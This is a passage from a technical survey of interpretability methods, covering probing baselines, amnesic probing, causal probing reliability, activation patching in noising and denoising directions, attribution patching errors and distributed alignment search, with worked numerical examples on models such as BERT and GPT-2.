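In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues show what can happen without such a comparison. They gave random weights to BERT, a language model, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages, the directions of greatest variation, correlated with the sentiment labels at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

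Some of those correlations may be luck, because one in twenty useless components will pass a test at that level. The probe succeeds because random weights scramble the input but don't erase it. A sentence with the word "terrible" still produces different activations from one without it, and a probe can learn the difference. Comparing a probe with random guessing shows whether the activations carry any information about the label, but finding out whether training contributed to that information requires a comparison with a random network.

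Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a significance test. They apply the same probing procedure to B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on 20 random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly from those on the random networks.

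The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single random network that matches the trained one makes a layer non-significant. The trained BERT's advantage also grew in the later layers. More random networks might have revealed a real difference.

The researcher must also decide what to randomise. To study whether a small model represents where places are, Méloux and colleagues kept its trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but by the final layers the trained model predicted coordinates significantly better than this baseline, so its layers had added more.

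Méloux and colleagues call the random network a very low bar. They propose treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. The researcher would specify a distribution of questions q about the network C, a set of permitted explanations e, and a measure of error D. The best explanation minimises the expected error

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

where q(C) is the true answer and S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the data do not identify one. Researchers would report how uncertain the estimate is and test it against specific alternatives, of which a random network is only the simplest. For an ordinary probe, e is a linear classifier and q asks only how likely each label is given the activations, so even a perfect estimate leaves open whether the model uses the property.

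### Present but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs in a large dataset whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense can't help to classify these pairs, since it never varies. They trained a second set of networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense on new sentences.

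In one of the recurrent networks that Ravichander and colleagues tested, the probe's accuracy for tense was 82.8% after training without variation in tense and 82.9% after ordinary training. They made the same comparison in each of four types of network for three properties: tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. In all twelve comparisons, the two accuracies were within 2.7 percentage points of each other.

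Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63%. This was still above the 50% expected by chance, and it was again about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

The sentences were selected imperfectly, because the automatic tense labels matched the probing benchmark's only 89% of the time. But an artificial task without this problem gave the same result. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, while half of the strings contained a "c" at a random later position. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less easily in networks with smaller hidden layers. Networks with spare capacity apparently tend to retain information that the task doesn't require.

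Large language models can also encode the right answer but fail to give it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a model chose the wrong candidate from a prompt. In the hardest condition reported, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the information as "present but not used", but it may have raised the probability of the right candidate without making it the top choice.

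### Removing what the probe found

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher can delete it from the activations and see whether the model's performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, whose task is to predict the word at each position:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation its component along the directions that the classifier uses.
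3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.

The first three steps are an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a single direction w of length 1, step 2 computes

h′ = h − (w · h) w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, −1), then w · h = 0.4 and h′ = (1.76, −1.32). Since w · h′ = 0, this classifier can no longer tell the examples apart. Step 3 is necessary because other directions may carry the same property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) rejects removing a single direction as a test of whether a model needs a property.

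Any deletion can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
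| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet deleting the boundary information did not reduce the model's word accuracy. Deleting grammatical relations reduced it the most, even though the probe for them was the least accurate. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy was −0.09, so probe accuracy did not predict how much the model used a property.

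Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the drops aren't directly comparable, because some properties required removing many more dimensions than others. The row for grammatical relations is nearly uninformative, because it required removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which ruins the model's performance almost regardless of which ones are removed. The clearest evidence that the model uses a property is for the 12 parts of speech, where random removal caused a drop of 4 points and targeted removal a drop of 32.

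What a model uses also depends on the input. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. These effects are small but go in the opposite direction from before. With the word hidden, deleting part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

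### When removal takes too little or too much

INLP deletes only information that a linear classifier can find. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers presumably rebuilt it from what the linear classifiers had missed.

INLP can also delete too much, because its classifiers may rely on correlated properties, which it then removes as well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares it with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE removes all linear information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three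 properties tested. This didn't happen with either of the other methods.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of error. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They then altered the activations to change whether they encoded the subject as singular or plural. They checked the result with separate validation probes, trained on other data in which the subject's number was independent of the other noun's.

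Completeness measures how close the validation probe's probabilities come to the intended ones. After a perfect deletion, the probe should assign 50% each to singular and plural. For a property with k values,

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probe still assigns 80% to singular, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. An intervention that reverses the property, say from singular to plural, should instead bring the probability of plural to 100%, and its completeness is simply 1 − δ.

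Selectivity here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's. It measures how little the intervention changes other properties:

selectivity = 1 − δ / m

Now δ is the change in the validation probe's probabilities for the other noun, and m is the largest change possible. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 70% to 60%, then δ = 0.1, m = 0.7 and selectivity is 0.86. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for leaving other properties intact.

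| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Reverses it, using INLP's linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses it, using a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

These figures are for BERT's last layer. In layers 1 to 9, non-linear methods such as FGSM were the most reliable, and no method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

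If an incomplete deletion leaves the behaviour unchanged, that does not show that the model does not use the property, because some of the information remains. INLP's low completeness is therefore a particular problem for negative results, such as the one for phrase boundaries. A change in behaviour after an unselective deletion does not show that the model used the property either, since the loss of other information may have caused the change.

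But a low score may partly result from errors by the validation probe. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so, as Canby and colleagues point out, the probe was never trained on activations like those that a deletion produces. Reversing the number produces activations closer to those for a real phrase, "the boys with the keys". Activation patching is more realistic still, since it inserts an activation from a real prompt.

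### Features that feed the probe but not the output

Removal experiments treat a probe's direction as a unit, although many features of the model may contribute to it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced these contributions in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP outputs using a small number of active features that are easier to follow. For each prompt, they listed the features that contributed most to a probe's score and those that contributed most to the model's next token. They then switched off three sets of features in turn. The table shows the change in the probe's score and, in brackets, how often the most probable next token changed.

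| Probe | Original score | Probe-only features off | Output-only features off | Shared features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 (0%) | −0.7 (100%) | −66.0 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 (0%) | +0.4 (100%) | −27.7 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 (0%) | +0.5 (92%) | +10.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 (25%) | 0.0 (100%) | −38.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, sentiment and reasoning, switching off the probe-only features changed the score considerably but never the next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts and generates text through separate circuits.

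That conclusion is too strong. Between 46% and 60% of the features behind each probe were shared with the output, and switching those off changed the next token in many cases. The zeros also follow partly from the definition of probe-only features, which are ones that the tracing method had not linked to the next token. The output-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.1 times as large as the probe-only sets. Finally, the most probable next token is a coarse measure, because a toxicity feature could change the tone of the following paragraph without changing the next word.

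*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using feature sets of equal size and including random features. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, switching off features used by both a true/false probe and the model's answer reversed the answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features used only by the probe and 1% for random features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the answer was most sensitive to, so a researcher could not have identified the important features from the probe's weights. In both studies, the model used part of what the probe read.

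### When a probe fails

A probe that performs at chance shows only that this probe, with this training data, did not find the property at this site. If the probe is linear, the model may still be using the information, because later layers are non-linear and can use information that the probe can't read. Elazar and colleagues' claim that the model cannot be using the information in such a case therefore doesn't hold for linear probes. For example, the first linear probes for black and white discs in Othello failed to read information that the model was using.

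The choice of probe matters even when every probe succeeds to some degree. Li, Cotterell and Sachan used three probes on GPT-2 to identify what type of phrase a group of words forms. Logistic regression on the last layer was right 71% of the time, an MLP that combined all the layers was right 82% of the time, and prompting was right 87% of the time. A researcher with only the first result would have underestimated what GPT-2 represents.

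A failed probe is more informative if the researcher can show that it would have found the property had it been there. One way is to add a weak artificial signal for the property to the activations and check that the same probe, trained on the same number of examples, detects it. Even then, the result only rules out a signal of that form and strength. The property could still be present in a different form or at another token position.

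## What does an activation patching score measure?

Unlike probing, patching can show that the model uses an activation, but the score depends on the two prompts, the direction of the patch, the corruption method and the metric. In GPT-2 small, one attention head ranks 2nd of 144 by effect when researchers patch in one direction and 142nd when they patch in the other.

### The prompt pair defines the variable

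A patch can only transfer what differs between the two prompts, as the earlier example of the Colosseum and the Louvre showed. It misses components that behave the same way in both runs, even if the model's output depends on them. If two properties differ between the prompts, the effect of a patch could come from either.

In indirect object identification (IOI), even a one-word edit can change two properties. The table compares the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with four corrupted versions.

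| Names in the prompt | Repeated name | Its place in the first clause | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (clean) | John | second | Mary |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | John |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | John |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | Mary |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | none | none | none |

Changing the last "John" to "Mary" changes both the repeated name and its position. If patching a head between these prompts changes the answer, the head could carry either "avoid John" or "avoid the second name". The next two rows change one property at a time.

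Wang and colleagues used such prompts to study the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. Both the name and its position mattered, but the position mattered more. To find the source of this information, they patched the heads that detect the repetition. Patching in outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads that detect the repetition therefore mainly carry the repeated name's position.

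When only the place changes, the right answer is "Mary" in both prompts. The clean and corrupted logit differences are then nearly equal, so the normalised patch score divides by almost zero. Researchers have to report the raw change in the logit difference instead.

Replacing all the names, as in the last row, also removes the repetition. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of corruption with swapping the two names. When all the names were replaced, head 5 of layer 5 (L5H5) had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. When the two names were swapped, neither L5H5 nor the three other Induction Heads ranked in the top 26. These heads help detect the repetition, and a swapped prompt still repeats a name.

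Replacing the names with new ones reveals more heads, but it is harder to tell what each head does because so much changes at once. So Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what a component tracks, and broad ones for checking that a proposed circuit is complete. The results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three Name Mover Heads when they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, but they detected all three with almost every technique when they changed the two names in the first clause.

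*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same approach to multiple-choice questions, using two kinds of corrupted prompt. One changes the symbol of the correct option, such as "B", and the other changes its content. If a single edit changed both, we could not tell whether a component handles the answer or the letter attached to it.

### Noising and denoising

The patch score defined earlier is for denoising (clean activations in the corrupted run). For noising, the reverse, the score is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch destroys:

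noising score = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The two scores can differ completely. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component combines them.

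- **AND:** the output is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Noising A gives the values 0 and 1, so the output falls from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising A gives 1 and 0, so the output stays at 0, an effect of 0.
- **OR:** the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Noising A gives 0 and 1, so the output stays at 1, an effect of 0. Denoising A gives 1 and 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1, an effect of 1.

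A researcher who only denoises will miss both inputs of an AND, and one who only noises will miss both inputs of an OR.

Transformers contain AND-like structures whenever one component depends on another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary, but denoising finds only the neuron.

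Denoising the neuron works because its clean activation reflects the clean values of everything before it. A high denoising score therefore doesn't show that the patched component computed the answer by itself. At the extreme, denoising the final token's residual stream after the last layer always gives a score of 1, because the output depends on nothing else.

### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the difference between noising and denoising from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that Vig and colleagues brought to language models. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the patched component. Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt, such as the logit difference, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt when M has its corrupted value. The decomposition uses five quantities:

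- The total effect (TE) is the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, Y(a) − Y(a′).
- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what denoising measures, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what noising measures, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
- The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of changing everything except M from corrupted to clean, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′).
- The interaction (INT) is how much the effect of M depends on whether the rest of the model is in its clean or corrupted state, Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

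Adding up the terms gives

NIE = PIE + INT and TE = PIE + PDE + INT

The table checks both equations for component A. The last column shows a component that outputs the average of A and B.

| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A denoised, Y(a′, M(a)) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A noised, Y(a, M(a′)) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
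| PDE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| INT | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| NIE = PIE + INT | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TE = PIE + PDE + INT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is positive if A requires B, negative if B can replace A, and zero if their contributions are additive. The names of these quantities vary, so a paper should state the formula or the direction of the patch. For example, Judea Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure.

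Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three factors: how far changing the prompt moves M, how far it moves the information that reaches later layers without passing through M, and the maximum curvature of the later layers' response. Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions.

To test this, they ranked the heads by average noising effect and by average denoising effect, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

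| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | Three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

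In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 41. In GPT-2 XL, a head's rank in one direction gives almost no information about its rank in the other.

The prompts in the first two rows are close, as the theory requires, but symmetry could also explain the high correlations in those rows. Either prompt in such a pair can serve as the clean one, and swapping them turns noising into denoising. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, each head's average noising effect equals its average denoising effect, even if interactions are large on individual prompts. A high correlation on symmetric data is therefore weak evidence that interactions are small.

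Interactions are also rare in the artificial transformers that researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. A program called Tracr compiles these models from short pieces of code, so their correct circuits are known in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and prompt pair that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. A method that ranks components correctly in compiled models may therefore fail in trained ones.

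### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered an OR-like structure by accident. They disabled all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the right name to the output. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct influence and called them Backup Name Mover Heads.

The table shows how such structures affect the two kinds of score. Each value is the change in the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs and rounded. The corrupted prompts use new names.

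| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction | Noising (NIE) | Rank, denoising | Rank, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |

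L9H9's score is nearly nine times as high under denoising as under noising. For L9H6, the sign changes. Replacing its output with a corrupted one slightly improves the model's answer, presumably because later heads overcompensate. A researcher who kept only the heads with the highest noising scores would discard one of the three heads that copy the right name.

Denoising misses other heads, such as L5H5, which helps to pass the position of the repeated name to later heads. In a prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol, this information can't make Mary more likely relative to John, because neither name is in the prompt to be copied. L5H5 therefore has almost no effect unless the rest of the model is processing the original names, as in the AND case.

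A negative interaction shows that something else in the model makes a head less important, but it doesn't identify what. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like Name Movers and have negative interactions. Three of them, including L10H10, don't seem to be substitutes for the Name Movers, because their noising effects barely change when the Name Movers are disabled. L10H2 has only a small interaction, but its noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could learn this only by patching groups of heads together.

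The compensation also occurs outside this circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that other layers compensate for a disabled attention layer even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation for single heads on ordinary text, across model families and sizes. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' estimate of about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible.

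A model can also compensate for a disabled component without using a spare one. GPT-2 small has two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name that the Name Movers promote. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the Name Movers are disabled, these two heads attend less to the name and so suppress it less. The paper attributes 39% of the recovery to this reduced suppression.

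Because heads interact, single-head scores also don't add up to the effect of patching several heads at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising all 144 heads also lowered it less than noising the 26 in 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. While the circuit is intact, noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model. Once the circuit has been noised, noising them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, so in that state they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. Whether these heads help or harm the model therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

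### Corruption with random noise

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of important tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", instead of writing a second prompt. They then restore clean activations one site at a time. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 XL and concluded that the model retrieves facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

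Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts. The patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak barely stood out when they replaced tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Across their variations of the experiment, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

They suspect that noise produces activations unlike any in training, and some of their results on IOI support this. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a token replacement, the heads attended just as selectively to the new correct name. After noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads gave a patch score of only 0.49 after noise, compared with 1.04 after token replacement. Noise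 also made one head look harmful, although it helps to detect the repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusions. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement produced a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist, because the corrupted prompt is then ordinary text.

The amount of noise also matters. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that different components became important. They argue that changing the amplitude changes the question, since different components may respond to small and large disturbances.

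Meng and colleagues also restored several adjacent layers at a time, so the measured effect includes interactions between the layers. In Zhang and Nanda's replication with noise, restoring five MLP layers together had a peak effect 1.75 times as large as the sum of the five separate effects. A peak from such an experiment is an effect of the whole group of layers and can't be attributed to the middle one.

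### Choice of metric

The normalised logit difference is the usual metric, partly because probability can miss harmful components. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as harmful if its effect was below −0.027, which excluded a Negative Name Mover Head with an effect of −0.022. With three new names, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither of the two negative heads. The logit difference detected both heads in both cases.

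The metric also affects where a fact seems to be retrieved. With token replacement in GPT-2 XL, the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times as large as the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Logit difference therefore gives much weaker evidence that recall is concentrated at the last token.

The logit difference can produce false positives, particularly in denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model can appear to partly restore the correct one. Suppose the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are 10 and 12 in the corrupted run, and the clean logit difference is 4. A damaging patch that reduces both logits to 9 raises the difference from −2 to 0. The patch score is 2/6, or 0.33, even though the patch lowered the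 logit for "Paris". Reporting the two logits separately would show that both fell.

Even with a fixed metric and type of corruption, the effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the mean for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. The mean over their 1,000 pairs can still be precise, but it doesn't describe what a head does on a typical prompt. It may also combine different mechanisms. Wu, Tonin and Cevher report that differently worded templates tend to activate different circuits (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026).

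### Errors in attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, which is expensive in large models. Attribution patching approximates all the effects on a prompt with a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. If δ is the difference that a patch makes to an activation h, and Y is the output, then

true effect = Y(h + δ) − Y(h)
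estimated effect = gradient of Y at h · δ

Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate, so its estimate is inaccurate if the response is curved. Suppose the output is Y = h² and the patch raises h from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at h = 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true value. If h started at 0, the gradient and the estimated effect would both be zero.

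Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was 7% of the range of exact effects for Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B, 18% for IOI in GPT-2 and 69% for factual recall in Pythia-410M. In one GPT-2 example, attribution patching underestimated the effect of a head in the IOI circuit by a factor of 4.4, and the head fell from 7th to 27th in the ranking.

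Most of the error came from curvature in the layers after the patched component. Correcting for the curvature of the component's own activation function made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation, and computing the product doesn't require constructing the matrix. In the example above, the second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the corrected estimate is exactly 8. For GPT-2 on IOI, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%.

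The correction can also overshoot. For Pythia-410M on IOI, one step increased the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. On factual recall, the errors were still between 32% and 64% after five steps, so these estimates cannot yet replace exact patching on that task.

Zhang and Wang flag an estimate as one that may be unreliable when the correction is large relative to the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, 40% of the components had a ratio above 0.3, and these included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the ratio is best used to choose which components to patch exactly.

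Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the error if the estimates are wrong in the same direction each time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that this is common. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts. Because the errors recur, they can also be corrected. For factual completion in two Qwen models, Zhang et al. measured exact effects on some prompts and used each component's average error there to adjust its estimates on other prompts. This cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%.

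Corrections to attribution patching can at best reproduce the exact noising or denoising score. Even the exact noising score includes the interaction between a component and the rest of the model.

### Claims that the scores support

A large score in either direction supports the claim that, on prompts like those tested, replacing the activation at the patched site changes the logit difference by the measured amount. The activation must carry something that differs between the prompts and affects later layers. If the prompts differ in several ways, the score doesn't show which difference matters. A large denoising score also doesn't show that the site computed the information, which may come from an earlier layer. These conclusions apply to whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a site. A patch along a learned direction needs further checks because it may itself create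 the measured effect.

A small score supports only the claim that patching this site alone, in this direction, had little effect on the metric. The component may be irrelevant, or it may process something that both prompts share. Its effects may also cancel out across prompts. If the researcher patched in only one direction, an interaction may have hidden the effect.

Patching in both directions doesn't rule out an interaction either. Suppose three components are all 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is the majority value. Noising any one of them leaves two 1s, so the output stays at 1, and denoising any one leaves two 0s, so the output stays at 0. Every component scores 0 in both directions, and its interaction with the rest of the model, as defined above, is also 0. Yet the three together determine the output, and patching any two of them flips it.

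If the noising and denoising scores differ, the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. A larger noising score suggests that the component needs other components to be working normally, as L5H5 does. A larger denoising score suggests that other components compensate for its loss, as happens with L9H9. Neither result identifies those other components. To test a suspected backup, the researcher can noise it once in the intact model and once with the main component already noised. If it is a backup, its effect should be larger the second time.

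## Can a successful patch create the effect it reports?

Whole-state patching copies everything that differs between two runs at the patched site, so it can't show which part of an activation carries the variable under study. Researchers therefore also patch single directions of an activation, and often use an algorithm to find a direction that changes the output as intended. Such a direction can change the output even at a site where copying the entire activation changes nothing. A similar problem arises when researchers edit a model at one location and treat a successful edit as evidence about where the model stores information.

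### Patching along one direction

Let b be the activation on the base prompt, which receives the patch, and s the activation on the source prompt, which supplies it. To patch along a direction v, a vector of length 1, the researcher replaces b with

h′ = b + (v · s − v · b) v

The result has the source's value along v and the base's values along every perpendicular direction.

Patching single neurons can miss a variable that the network stores along a direction spanning several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) gives the example of a small network that checks whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It computes h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The base input, p = 0 and q = 1, gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input, p = q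 = 1, gives (0.60, 1.28). A patch that transfers only p should change the answer to "yes". Patching h₁ alone gives a sum of 1.54, and patching h₂ alone gives 0.94, so the answer stays "no" in both cases. Patching along v = (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88, and the answer changes to "yes".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns v from examples:

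1. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "compare p and q with 1, then combine the results", and picks one of its variables.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the causal model gives the output that should follow if this variable took its value from the source.
3. The algorithm patches the network along v and compares its output with that prediction.
4. It adjusts v by gradient descent to bring the two closer together, and repeats.

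DAS can also learn several perpendicular directions at once, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns how many to use. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted output. Training rewards directions that produce that output when patched, whether or not the network normally uses them.

### The dormant pathway

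Suppose the activation at some site is (1, 0) on the source prompt and (−1, 0) on the base prompt, and the rest of the network depends only on the second number. That number is 0 on both prompts, so this site contributes nothing to the difference between the two outputs. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's value along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2, so

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

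The second number is now 1, which changes the output, even though that number is 0 for both prompts. Copying the entire activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

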